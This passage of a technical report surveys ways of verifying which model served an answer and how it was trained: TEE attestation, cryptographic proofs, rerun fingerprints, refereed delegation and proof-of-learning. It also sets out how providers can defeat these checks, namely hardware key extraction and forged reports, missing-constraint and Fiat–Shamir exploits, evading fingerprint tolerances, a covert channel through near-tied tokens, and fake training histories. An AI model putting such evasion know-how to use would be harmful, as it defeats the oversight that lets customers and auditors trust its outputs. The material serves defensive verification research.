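Firmware version 20 receives the seed hashed 235 times, and version 10 receives it hashed 245 times. The newer firmware can hash its value ten more times to obtain the older one, but the older firmware cannot reverse the hashes to obtain the newer one. Someone who breaks version 10 should therefore be unable to sign reports as version 20. Shen and Qin extracted the unhashed seed using only software, so they could calculate the key for every version.

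AMD replied that the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed, and that no further action was necessary. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that firmware released since 2021 blocks this first step. But the operator chooses the firmware and can reinstall an old version. The separate keys were meant to limit the damage from such a rollback, but they can't once the seed has been exposed. A cautious verifier would stop accepting reports from Milan chips.

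| Attack | Processors | Access and equipment | What the researchers could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Physical, under $1,000 | Extract the SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 memory | Physical, under €50 | Read and alter protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | Physical, under $1,000, plus control of the kernel | Forge SGX and TDX reports, and extract keys from AMD virtual machines |
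| Fabricked (2026) | AMD Zen 5, with patches for Zen 3 and Zen 4 too | Control of host software and firmware | Read and alter protected memory, and forge reports |
| Attack on the root seed (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of host software and firmware | Forge reports for any firmware version |

### Why one extracted key is enough

A remote customer sees only a signed file, not the chip. A forger who has a chip's key can produce the same kind of file, and the customer's software cannot distinguish it from a genuine one.

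Most verifiers also accept any genuine chip of a supported type. An operator can therefore extract a key from one machine, separate from the servers that handle customers' requests, and use it to sign a report for an approved loader that isn't running anywhere. If the operator includes the hash of its own signing key in that report, it can use that signing key to sign answers from a cheap model together with the value *c* of an expensive one. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the operator can sign a fresh one on request.

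Someone who steals a signing key can also backdate reports, so an auditor can rely on a stored report only if someone published its hash, or otherwise fixed its date, before the theft.

The forger is limited because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to an identifier for one chip (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Someone who compared many customers' reports might notice that a single chip seemed to be serving a whole data centre's traffic. To avoid this, the forger would have to extract keys from more chips.

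### The operator as adversary

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, describes a threat model that assumes the cloud company might attack through the host software it operates but won't attack the hardware it owns.

Trusting the operator not to tamper with its own servers is often reasonable for privacy. A large cloud company has little to gain from reading one customer's files this way, and it would lose a great deal if anyone found out. A claim about how an output was produced is different because it concerns the operator's own conduct. A provider that swaps in a cheaper model saves money on every request, and it has unlimited time with the machine. An attack that needs $1,000 of equipment would cost little compared with those savings. The main deterrent is that employees would have to take part and might reveal it.

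Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, many of which accept any machine that passes attestation, regardless of who runs it or where. The researchers broke the guarantees of several such services, including one that handles millions of dollars a month.

### What the chip makers reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the findings about memory, but say their products never promised to withstand physical attacks. Intel points to a 2021 paper in which it stated this limit, and did not plan to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps that position and lists the affected platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announces no fix because physical attacks are out of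 scope.

The reply is fair, judged by the companies' own documents. But it means that when the provider holds the machine, a claim about how an output was produced relies on a property the chipmaker does not guarantee.

According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company issued firmware in December 2025 against a different physical attack, even though it considered that attack out of scope as well.

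### Proposed remedies

A lasting fix requires better memory encryption, because current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which both TEE.fail and Battering RAM exploit. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers avoided this problem but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing chips with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some newer Intel processors have an integrity mode that helps against attacks that alter memory, such as Battering RAM.

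Until better chips arrive, most proposals try to establish who controls a machine. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the identifier of every chip in its guarded buildings. A customer accepts a report only if the chip is on that organisation's list. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the chip's certificate at once, without waiting for the chip maker.

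Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD can issue keys that tie a report to a particular cloud company. Other researchers link the TEE to a separate security chip in the server. This takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and also exposes the system to that chip's weaknesses.

These schemes stop an outsider from passing off a machine at home as one in a guarded data centre. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. So if an AI company signs the list for its own data centre, the customer still has to trust the company. The list is stronger evidence when a developer rents its servers and the cloud company signs, because the two would have to collude to deceive the customer.

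Proof of Cloud, an alliance of several independent organisations, keeps a public register of chips and their locations. Before adding a machine, the members require evidence such as a visit by a member or a tamper-evident radio tag, and a majority has to approve the entry. This is slow and expensive, but it means a provider can't register a machine alone.

Requiring evidence from several chip makers, as Apple does for some components in Google's data centres, also makes forgery harder, but only if the reports provably come from the same machine. In TEE.fail, the GPU report came from a second vendor but was borrowed from another machine, so it added no protection. Two processor makers may also share a weakness, as Intel and AMD do with their memory encryption.

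### When the hash in a proof is predictable

A proof is supposed to be sound against any prover, even a provider that tampers with its own computer. A false claim can still pass if there is a flaw in the mathematics or the code.

The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes, and the argument for its security depends on those hashes being truly random. But a real hash function is a short public program, and the calculation being proved can include that program.

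In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this to attack a standard proof system based on GKR. They constructed a calculation that works out in advance which "random" point the verifier will check. It can then produce a false result that agrees with the true one at that point, much as a provider that knew the vector (4, 7) could send a false matrix product. They showed how to do this for any hash function. Earlier examples of such failures used artificial protocols that nobody would deploy.

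Researchers have shown that for any calculation, someone can write another version that gives the same output on every input but lets a prover get a false output accepted. The verifier therefore needs to know how the program was written as well as what it computes.

The attack needs a specially designed calculation, and a language model with a published architecture leaves less room for one than a system that proves arbitrary programs. Anyone reading the model's description would probably notice a hash function among its layers. A hash function hidden in the secret weights would be much harder to notice, though it is unclear whether anyone could hide one there and still have a working model. One proposed defence is to use a hash that takes more steps than the calculation being proved, so that the calculation can't contain it.

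Programmers more often make the simpler mistake of leaving part of the statement out of the Fiat–Shamir hash. The prover can then choose that part after it knows the "random" numbers. In 2023, Quang Dao and colleagues surveyed open-source proof software and found this mistake in 36 implementations of 12 proof systems.

### Missing constraints

In cryptographic proofs, a *circuit* is the list of equations a prover must satisfy. If its author omits one, a proof can be valid for the remaining equations and still establish nothing useful.

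The earlier rounding example, in which the provider divides v = 34,969 by 256 to get a quotient u and a remainder r, shows how this happens. The proof has to cover two conditions:

v = 256u + r

0 ≤ r ≤ 255

Only u = 136 and r = 153 satisfy both conditions. Suppose the author leaves out the second condition. The provider can then claim that u is 1,000 and set r to 34,969 − 256,000 = −221,031, which is a valid number in the field, and the first equation still holds. The provider can choose any u and calculate an r to match. Since a model rounds after nearly every multiplication, this omission would let the provider set the activations to whatever gives the answer it wants.

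Ordinary testing doesn't catch the missing equation, because an honest prover calculates the right u and its proofs all pass. Developers quickly notice the opposite mistake, an extra equation, because it makes honest proofs fail.

In 2024, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities in proof software from audit reports, public disclosures and lists of known bugs. Ninety-nine were in circuits, and 95 of those came from missing constraints. Most of the software served blockchains, where theft is profitable and companies commission audits. The counts depend on what auditors looked for and published, so they don't give an error rate for AI proofs. But provers for language models need the same range checks and lookups, and far fewer people have examined these provers.

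### How FlashProve's developers checked their verifier

FlashProve addresses these risks with a soundness proof for its protocol and a verifier, both written in the proof language Lean. Help Net Security reports that this verifier is proven in Lean to accept only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The Lean verifier is slow and serves as a reference. A fast C++ verifier is provided for everyday use, and it gave the same verdict as the Lean version on every test proof.

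This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary audit, but agreement on test proofs doesn't rule out an unusual forged proof that the C++ version would accept and the Lean version would reject, and an attacker would look for one. A customer with a lot at stake could also run the slow Lean verifier.

Anthropic also admits that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code might not match, so someone has to read the Lean statements by hand. The repository includes an interactive tool to help. Because Lean can't check whether the right theorem was stated, the reader would need to check that it describes the intended model, including every rounding rule, and what it assumes about the hash function.

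The prover has not been formally verified. This hardly affects soundness, because a sound verifier rejects proofs of false statements even when the prover is faulty. It matters more to the provider, because a bug in the prover could produce proofs that leak information about the weights.

### Finding and repairing the faults

Outsiders have trouble finding hardware faults because much of the design is secret. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent of the mechanism they attacked but gave up because it was proprietary and undocumented. They could study AMD's because AMD had published some documentation and source code. They reported Fabricked in August 2025, and AMD published its advisory in April 2026. Once a fix exists, customers can refuse reports from older firmware, as long as nobody has extracted the keys for the new version.

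A fault in a proof system can go unnoticed for years, even when the circuit and verifier are public and anyone can inspect them. Once found, it can be repaired by changing software. The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 with a flaw that would have let an attacker create coins from nothing. A cryptographer working for its developers found the flaw in March 2018, and the developers fixed it that October and disclosed it in February 2019. They saw no sign that anyone had used it, but they could not be certain because the proofs were designed to hide the transactions.

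| Fault | Repair | What becomes of earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak memory encryption | New chips, and until then a list of trusted machines | Reports are doubtful if the operator had access to the chip |
| Flaw in the chip's firmware | An update, after which verifiers reject older versions | Reports from the old firmware are doubtful |
| Extracted attestation key | Revocation, once someone knows which chip it came from | Reports signed with the key are doubtful unless someone fixed their date before the theft |
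| Missing constraint | A corrected circuit and verifier | The provider has to prove the answers again |
| Bug in the verifier's code | A corrected verifier | Anyone can check the stored proofs again |

If a provider has kept the weights, the input and any random seeds, it can generate a new proof for an old answer under corrected rules, and a false answer will then fail the check. But it can't now attest to what a server was running last year. The nearest substitute is to run the same request on a trustworthy machine and compare the answers.

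## Can repeating part of the computation replace a full proof?

A verifier that reruns a small sample of a provider's answers, or parts of them, can usually catch regular cheating. These checks take far less computation than cryptographic proofs, and most of them work on ordinary floating-point models. However, they provide much weaker evidence about any single answer, and each requires something a proof does not, such as a verifier with the weights or an honest second provider.

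Running the same model on the same input often produces different text, so an honest provider can fail the obvious check of rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran one input 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different outputs, even with the random choice of tokens switched off.

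### Why honest runs differ

A computer rounds after each floating-point addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In bf16, a common 16-bit format, a number has eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 the format can hold only even numbers, and 257 rounds to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 therefore has two possible results:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

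GPUs keep their running totals in a more precise format, which makes these errors smaller but does not remove them.

Each entry of a matrix product in a language model is a sum of thousands of terms. The GPU splits the sum into pieces, works on them in parallel and combines the results. How it splits the sum depends on the shape of the matrices, which depends on the *batch size*, the number of requests the server is handling together. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was. It can also depend on the hardware, because the matrix circuits of an A100 add eight products at a time to the running total and other generations of chips group them differently. Any of these differences can change the choice between nearly tied tokens, and with it the rest of the reply.

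### Making a rerun exact

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), these routines reduce throughput by about 20%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that similar routines for its DeepSeek-V4 models have minimal overhead. Even with such routines, both sides need the same hardware and software to get identical results.

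Cankaya argues that providers can keep their usual routines if they record the conditions of each run. In tests with unmodified serving software, repeated runs agreed to the last bit whenever these were the same:

- the model of GPU
- the weights, in the number format that the provider uses
- the way the provider splits the model across GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom routines
- the batch size in each forward pass

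The verifier also needs the sampling settings and the random seed to reproduce the choice of tokens. Cankaya found exceptions only in some routines for integer-quantised weights, where parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. A provider can therefore report how many requests it was processing, and if necessary their lengths, without revealing what other customers wrote.

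The verifier does not need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step on four types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test on an attention block of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models.

If reruns are exact, a provider can attach a hash of its final activations to each answer, and the verifier can compare hashes. Rounding errors then become useful evidence, because hiding an extra request in a batch changes the batch size and usually the rounding too. Batch-invariant routines would remove this evidence.

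All this requires the provider to disclose its software in detail. Where that isn't possible, the verifier has to allow for some difference between honest runs.

### Comparing fingerprints of the activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the provider send a short fingerprint of its activations along with the text:

1. After every 32 new tokens, the provider picks the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer.
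2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through their positions and values, and sends the coefficients.
3. The verifier puts the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass.
4. It finds the 128 largest activations in its own run and compares them with the polynomial's values at the same positions.
5. It accepts if the differences stay below fixed thresholds.

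The method uses large activations because rounding disturbs them less than small ones. At two bytes per coefficient, the fingerprint is 258 bytes, compared with 262 kB for all the last-layer activations of 32 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B.

Checking is faster than generation because the verifier needs only one pass. Ong and colleagues say it can be up to 100 times as fast, while Karvonen and colleagues say it is typically 3 to 5 times as fast.

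Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC accepted every honest run in their tests, even when the verifier used a different GPU. It rejected every run with a different model, a hidden instruction, such as one to praise tacos, or 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. But they chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in these experiments, so the results probably overstate its accuracy. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds fail to detect minor changes such as quantisation.

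Activation-DiFR creates a fingerprint by multiplying the activations by a random matrix that both sides know, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. The verifier repeats the calculation and measures the distance between the two results. It sets the threshold for an acceptable distance using honest runs of that model. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly, and the fingerprints needed 25% to 75% less data than those of earlier methods.

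An activation fingerprint does not show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could let a small model write the reply, run the text through the advertised model once and send a genuine fingerprint. This could save compute if the small model uses little enough, because the advertised model needs much less compute to process a finished reply than to generate one. Karvonen and colleagues' own figures support this, although they argue that the provider saves nothing because it still has to run the full model.

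### Comparing the tokens

Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens directly. It relies on a common way of choosing them, in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature determines how much the random numbers affect the choice. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so they should nearly always pick the same token.

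The verifier puts the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model, adds the random numbers and calculates, for each position,

δ = highest total − total of the token that the provider sent.

Suppose three tokens have these values at temperature 1:

| Token | Score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.20 | 0.10 | 5.30 |
| B | 4.60 | 0.69 | 5.29 |
| C | 2.10 | 0.40 | 2.50 |

The verifier would pick A. δ is 0 if the provider sent A, 0.01 if it sent B, and 2.80 if it sent C. Rounding could easily explain a difference of 0.01, but it could not explain 2.80. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages the results over many tokens, and compares that average with those from honest runs.

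In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched between honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection using AUC, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance, and allowed at most 1% of honest batches to fail. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation from 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999. Most of the black-box audits described earlier had failed to detect quantised copies of a model. A smaller change, storing the model's record of earlier tokens in 8 bits, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

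Token-DiFR was also tested against a simple way to cheat, adjusting the temperature of a quantised model until its tokens looked as likely, on average, as those of the real one. A test based on that average did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the cheating.

The test had more trouble when honest runs varied widely. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and a mixture of GPU types, the standard version could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, although giving more weight to rare large deviations helped. One honest implementation of the same model differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit change did. Someone therefore has to decide which differences count as noise before the test can show whether a provider broke its promise.

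Token-DiFR adds no work for the provider, but the provider has to accept a seed. Sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so anyone with the weights of an open model can already test a service that sells access to that model. Karvonen and colleagues did this in a small study of companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B.

### Following one random path

A customer without the weights or a large GPU cannot use any of these checks. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose one that she could run on a small computer. The developer publishes a Merkle-tree commitment to the weights beforehand. Then:

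1. The provider runs the model and commits to every activation.
2. The customer picks a random neuron in the output layer. (A neuron here is the place in a layer that holds one activation.)
3. The provider opens that neuron's activation, all the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
4. The customer recalculates the neuron's activation and compares it with the one the provider committed to.
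5. She picks one of the neurons that feed into it at random, and repeats the check layer by layer until she reaches the input.

In practice, after the provider has committed, she sends one random number, which determines the whole path. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking a single random neuron, but different models often have similar activations in their early layers, so a check there would usually pass even if the provider had used a different model. A full path always includes the later layers, where models differ most.

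On a computer with one RTX 3090 GPU, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations of Llama-2-7B, and the customer took 12.44 milliseconds to run the check. On the same computer, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to generate a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. The new proofs are larger, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. The tables of committed activations had 64 rows, which suggests a text of only 64 tokens, so longer texts would take more time.

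The check gains speed by giving up soundness. Anchuri and colleagues instead assume *trace separation*, which means that two models with clearly different outputs also have different activations in many places. If this holds, and if a random path finds such differences, the check catches a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's activations. The chance of missing such a provider is at most the chance that the assumption fails plus the chance that the path misses the differences.

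The evidence comes from a few models. Anchuri and colleagues compared the basic and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on 25 texts. The average difference along the paths grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge activations that would fit the real weights, but in about 3.5 million tested paths, no forgery came closer than 0.37 to the true activations. These results provide little evidence about a quantised copy of the same model, whose activations would be much closer to the real ones. The researchers leave the effect of rounding in quantised models to future work.

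A provider that can forge activations freely can do better by running the right model, changing one activation in a layer of 4,096 neurons and computing the rest correctly from there. This may change the answer, but only one neuron is inconsistent with the neurons that feed into it, and a random path includes that neuron with a probability of 1 in 4,096. To find it with 95% probability, the customer would need to check about 12,300 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the paths would total 42 GB, three times the size of the model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave security against such providers as an open problem for language models.

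The method also reveals some of the weights each time, so it suits only open models unless someone adds a zero-knowledge layer. The customer has to supply the random number herself, because if a hash supplied it, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, a provider with a good chance of passing each attempt could retry until it passed.

### Letting two providers settle a dispute

In *refereed delegation*, a customer sends the same job to at least two providers and is guaranteed the correct result for that job as long as at least one of them is honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this older idea from cryptography to neural networks.

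If both providers return the same answer, the customer accepts it. If they disagree, a referee looks for the point where their calculations diverged. The referee can be the customer herself. For inference, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The referee finds the first forward pass on which the providers disagree.
2. Each provider sends a list of hashes for that pass, one for every operation. Each hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs and its place in the model.
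3. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ. The providers agree on everything before it.
4. Each provider reveals the details of that operation. If one of them used the wrong operation or the wrong input, the referee can see this without calculating anything.
5. If only the outputs differ, the referee obtains the inputs, reruns the operation and rejects any provider whose output is wrong.

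The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model, and can split a large matrix product further if necessary.

Rounding would break this scheme, because two honest providers with different GPUs would disagree and the referee would reject at least one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions on any GPU that follows the same floating-point standard. The GPU still computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. On A100s, this made inference take 58% longer for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. On an older T4, the smaller model took 218% longer.

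With two providers and the 98% slowdown, the total computation is about four times that of a single ordinary run. FlashProve, by comparison, needs 70 to 95 times the computation of reading a prompt. But RepOps works only on a single GPU and only with 32-bit numbers. Commercial services use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which are much faster, so the real factor would be higher than four. Large models also need several GPUs, and Arun and colleagues leave multi-GPU support to future work.

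If all the providers are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong answer. They could collude or all rent machines in the same compromised data centre. A closed model may have just one provider, or several that depend on its developer, in which case comparing providers' answers adds little assurance.

### How many answers to check

An auditor doesn't have to check every answer. If a provider cheats on a fraction f of its requests and the auditor checks n requests at random,

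chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For f = 1%, 100 checks catch the provider with a probability of 63%, 300 checks with 95% and 459 checks with 99%. The total number of requests hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than n. Rarer cheating needs proportionally more checks:

| Share of false answers | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | Almost certain |
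| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The provider must commit to its answers and fingerprints before the auditor chooses which answers to recompute. The auditor must choose from real traffic, because providers can recognise test questions. Real traffic contains customers' prompts, so someone has to agree to show them to the auditor.

The formula also assumes that each check chooses a request independently. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 requests would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of requests. But those 3,200 requests come from 50 complete batches of 64. A provider that swaps models will normally do so for a whole batch, so the auditor has only 50 independent chances to catch it, and the probability falls to about 5%. Checking one request from each of many batches would be better.

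The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false answer and never rejects an honest one. If a check detects a false answer only with probability d, f × d replaces f. A random path finds the forged activation once in 4,096 attempts, so an auditor would need about 1.2 million checks for a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats this way on 1% of requests.

False alarms matter as much. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of honest answers, an honest provider will fail about three of 300 checks, and one that cheats on 1% of requests will fail about six. An honest provider would fail six or more about 8% of the time, so six failures would be weak grounds for an accusation. Exact reruns have no false alarms of this kind, so one mismatch is enough for an accusation if the record of the run is correct.

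Small deviations can also go undetected if they fall within the tolerance for noise from honest computation. A provider could save a little money by storing some numbers less precisely, or send hidden messages through its choices between nearly tied tokens. If it could choose between two tokens at 2% of positions, a reply of 500 tokens could carry 10 hidden bits, and a million replies a day could carry 1.25 MB. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of model weights would take over 2,000 years, but an encryption key would fit in a few dozen replies. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit such a channel but not eliminate it.

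### Weights, honest partners and penalties

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the provider has to do | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The weights, and a matching GPU or an emulator | Record its software, hardware and batch sizes | A complete record |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The weights and a GPU | Send fingerprints | The real model having written the text |
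| Token-DiFR | The weights and a GPU | Use an agreed seed | Honest runs varying less than dishonest ones |
| Random paths | The commitment *c* and a live exchange | Commit to its activations and reveal some weights | The provider cheating only by running another model |
| Verde | Enough computing power for one operation | Use reproducible routines and supply hashes | At least one honest provider |

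For open models, anyone with a suitable GPU can verify outputs. For closed models, the developer could use the methods that require the weights, either to check cloud companies that serve its model or to find faults in its own service. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. Customers of a closed model would need an auditor whom the developer trusts with the weights.

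Random checks deter cheating only if getting caught costs more than cheating earns. Ong and colleagues propose a network in which providers earn rewards for valid answers and pay penalties for invalid ones, and Anchuri and colleagues rely on similar incentives. Suppose a provider saves one cent per request by swapping in a cheaper model, and does this for 1% of a million requests a day, gaining $100 a day. With 100 perfect checks a day, it has a 63% chance of getting caught, so any penalty above about $160 makes the swap unprofitable on average.

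Suppose that falsifying one particular answer is worth $100,000 to the provider. The same 100 checks have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that answer, so the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter this. A customer with that much at stake should have her own answer checked instead of relying on a random sample. She can do so afterwards, as long as the provider committed to the necessary records when it sent the answer.

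## Can saved checkpoints show how a model was trained?

The checks described so far take a model's weights as given. A customer or regulator may also want to know where the weights came from, such as whether the developer trained the model on medical records or copied it from a competitor. Developers routinely save *checkpoints*, copies of the weights at points during training. An auditor who has these can rerun parts of the training and compare the results with the saved weights. Such checks catch many false accounts using a small fraction of the compute needed for training, but nobody has proved them secure, and they can miss a small amount of undisclosed data.

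### Why finished weights do not reveal their history

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, measures the model's error on them (the *loss*) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

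Consider a model with a single weight w, which predicts wx for an input x. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, an example with input x and correct answer y changes w to w + 0.1x(y − wx). Starting from w = 1, example A with x = 1 and y = 3 gives

1 + 0.1 × 1 × (3 − 1) = 1.2,

and example B with x = 2 and y = 3 gives

1 + 0.1 × 2 × (3 − 2) = 1.2.

Nobody can tell from the number 1.2 which example the trainer used. Different examples are less likely to produce identical weights in a model with billions of them, but the finished weights still show only where training ended, not the steps that led there.

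An auditor also can't recover the training path by training a second model and looking for a match. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) repeatedly trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The finished models were nearly as far apart as unrelated ones. The straight-line distance between their weight vectors was 71.5 on average, while two vectors of the same length (about 55.5) at right angles would be 78.5 apart.

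### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a record of the path. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over ownership, in which a thief has the finished weights but not the history. The method works like this:

1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps.
2. It records which examples it used at each step, a signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
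3. It encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.
4. The verifier checks that the starting weights look like a random draw from the stated distribution, or that they come with a proof of their own.
5. For each pass over the data, she picks the few segments in which the weights moved furthest and reruns them from the saved checkpoints.
6. She accepts the record if every rerun ends close enough to the next checkpoint.

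If Wₜ₊ₖ is the saved checkpoint and W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's result, the condition in step 6 is

distance(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance for the rounding differences between machines. Step 4 stops a thief from training a stolen model a little further and calling the stolen weights a lucky start. For ResNet-20, the statistical test could tell trained weights from random ones after seven steps on average, when the model was barely better than guessing.

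Suppose the one-weight model has two more training examples, C with x = 1 and y = 2, and D with x = 2 and y = 5. The trainer takes six steps and saves the weight after every second one:

| Segment | Weight at the start | Examples, in order | Weight at the end | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | A, D | 1.720 | 0.720 |
| 2 | 1.720 | C, B | 1.649 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 1.649 | D, A | 2.090 | 0.441 |

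The verifier picks segment 1 because the weight moved furthest there. She starts from 1.000, trains on A and D, and gets 1.721 on her machine. This is within her tolerance of 0.01 of the saved weight, so she accepts the record. If the trainer had also used an undisclosed example with x = 1 and y = 0, the saved weight would be 1.548. Her result would differ from it by about 0.17, and she would reject the record. But she would not notice if the trainer had used B instead of A in the first step, because both change the weight to 1.2.

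The verifier reruns short segments because small differences from the original run build up over many steps. Jia and colleagues divided the error of a rerun by the distance between two independently trained models, so an error near 1 means the rerun ended about as far from the original as a separately trained model would. For ResNet-20, the error was 0.001 when they reran single steps and 0.955 when they reran all 78,000 steps from the same start. Saving a checkpoint about once per pass over the data kept the error well below 1.

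The storage needed is the number of checkpoints times the size of the model. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so 200 checkpoints at four bytes per weight take 216 MB, and a checkpoint at every step would take 84 GB. For a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, one checkpoint is 800 GB and a thousand are 800 TB. An exact restart also needs the running averages that most training software keeps for each weight, and saving them takes more storage.

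### Why a tolerance leaves room for false histories

Honest reruns of the same training differ slightly, so the allowed difference, δ, can't be zero. A thief can exploit this by inventing a training history in which each checkpoint differs from the previous one by less than δ.

In the example, the thief has the finished weight, 2.090, and claims to have started from 1.000. He writes down 200 checkpoints at equal intervals of 0.00545 and claims a learning rate so small that training hardly changes anything. When the verifier reruns the first segment, the weight stays at 1.000. The next checkpoint is 1.00545, which is within the tolerance of 0.01, so the segment passes, and so do all the others, even though the thief never trained anything.

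Fang and colleagues used this attack on two image classifiers, and the false checkpoints passed even when the verifier reran every segment. Making each one takes about as much computation as one forward pass. They also attacked the rule for choosing segments. If the verifier reruns the five segments with the largest weight changes in each pass over the data, the thief can train five genuine segments with a large learning rate, so that the verifier picks those, and invent the rest.

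An earlier attack, described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), also kept every movement small. It altered training images too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make the gradients almost vanish. It also chose starting weights that lay near the finished ones but still looked random. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, false histories of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed and took less time to make than the real training. Fang and colleagues say that this attack, unlike their own, works only with long segments and a wide tolerance, both of which the verifier can reduce.

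Fang wrote that paper with all seven people who had proposed proof-of-learning, and they suggested a partial fix. The verifier can make the tolerance depend on how far the weights moved, accepting a segment only if the difference between the saved and repeated movements is smaller than either movement. In the example, the weights hardly move in the rerun, so a difference of 0.00545 is far too large. This rule stopped every known attack in their tests.

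The rule is not provably secure, because nobody can predict exactly how much honest runs should differ, and a cleverer attacker may be able to keep a forgery within that variation. It is also unknown whether someone who has the finished weights could construct a genuine training path to them with less computation than training requires. Fang and colleagues tried this and failed. From a different random start, no single training image moved the weights closer to the target. They still conclude that robustness cannot currently be formally proved, since a proof depends on unsolved problems in the theory of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists both scaling proof-of-learning and making it resist attacks as unsolved.

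Publishing a dated commitment to the data and checkpoints helps in an ownership dispute because the thief's record will be later than the owner's, but the record can still be false. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that holds the Merkle root of the training documents' identifiers and a commitment to the weights at each checkpoint, and acknowledges that these entries don't verify that the training was done correctly.

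### Testing whether a model has seen the data

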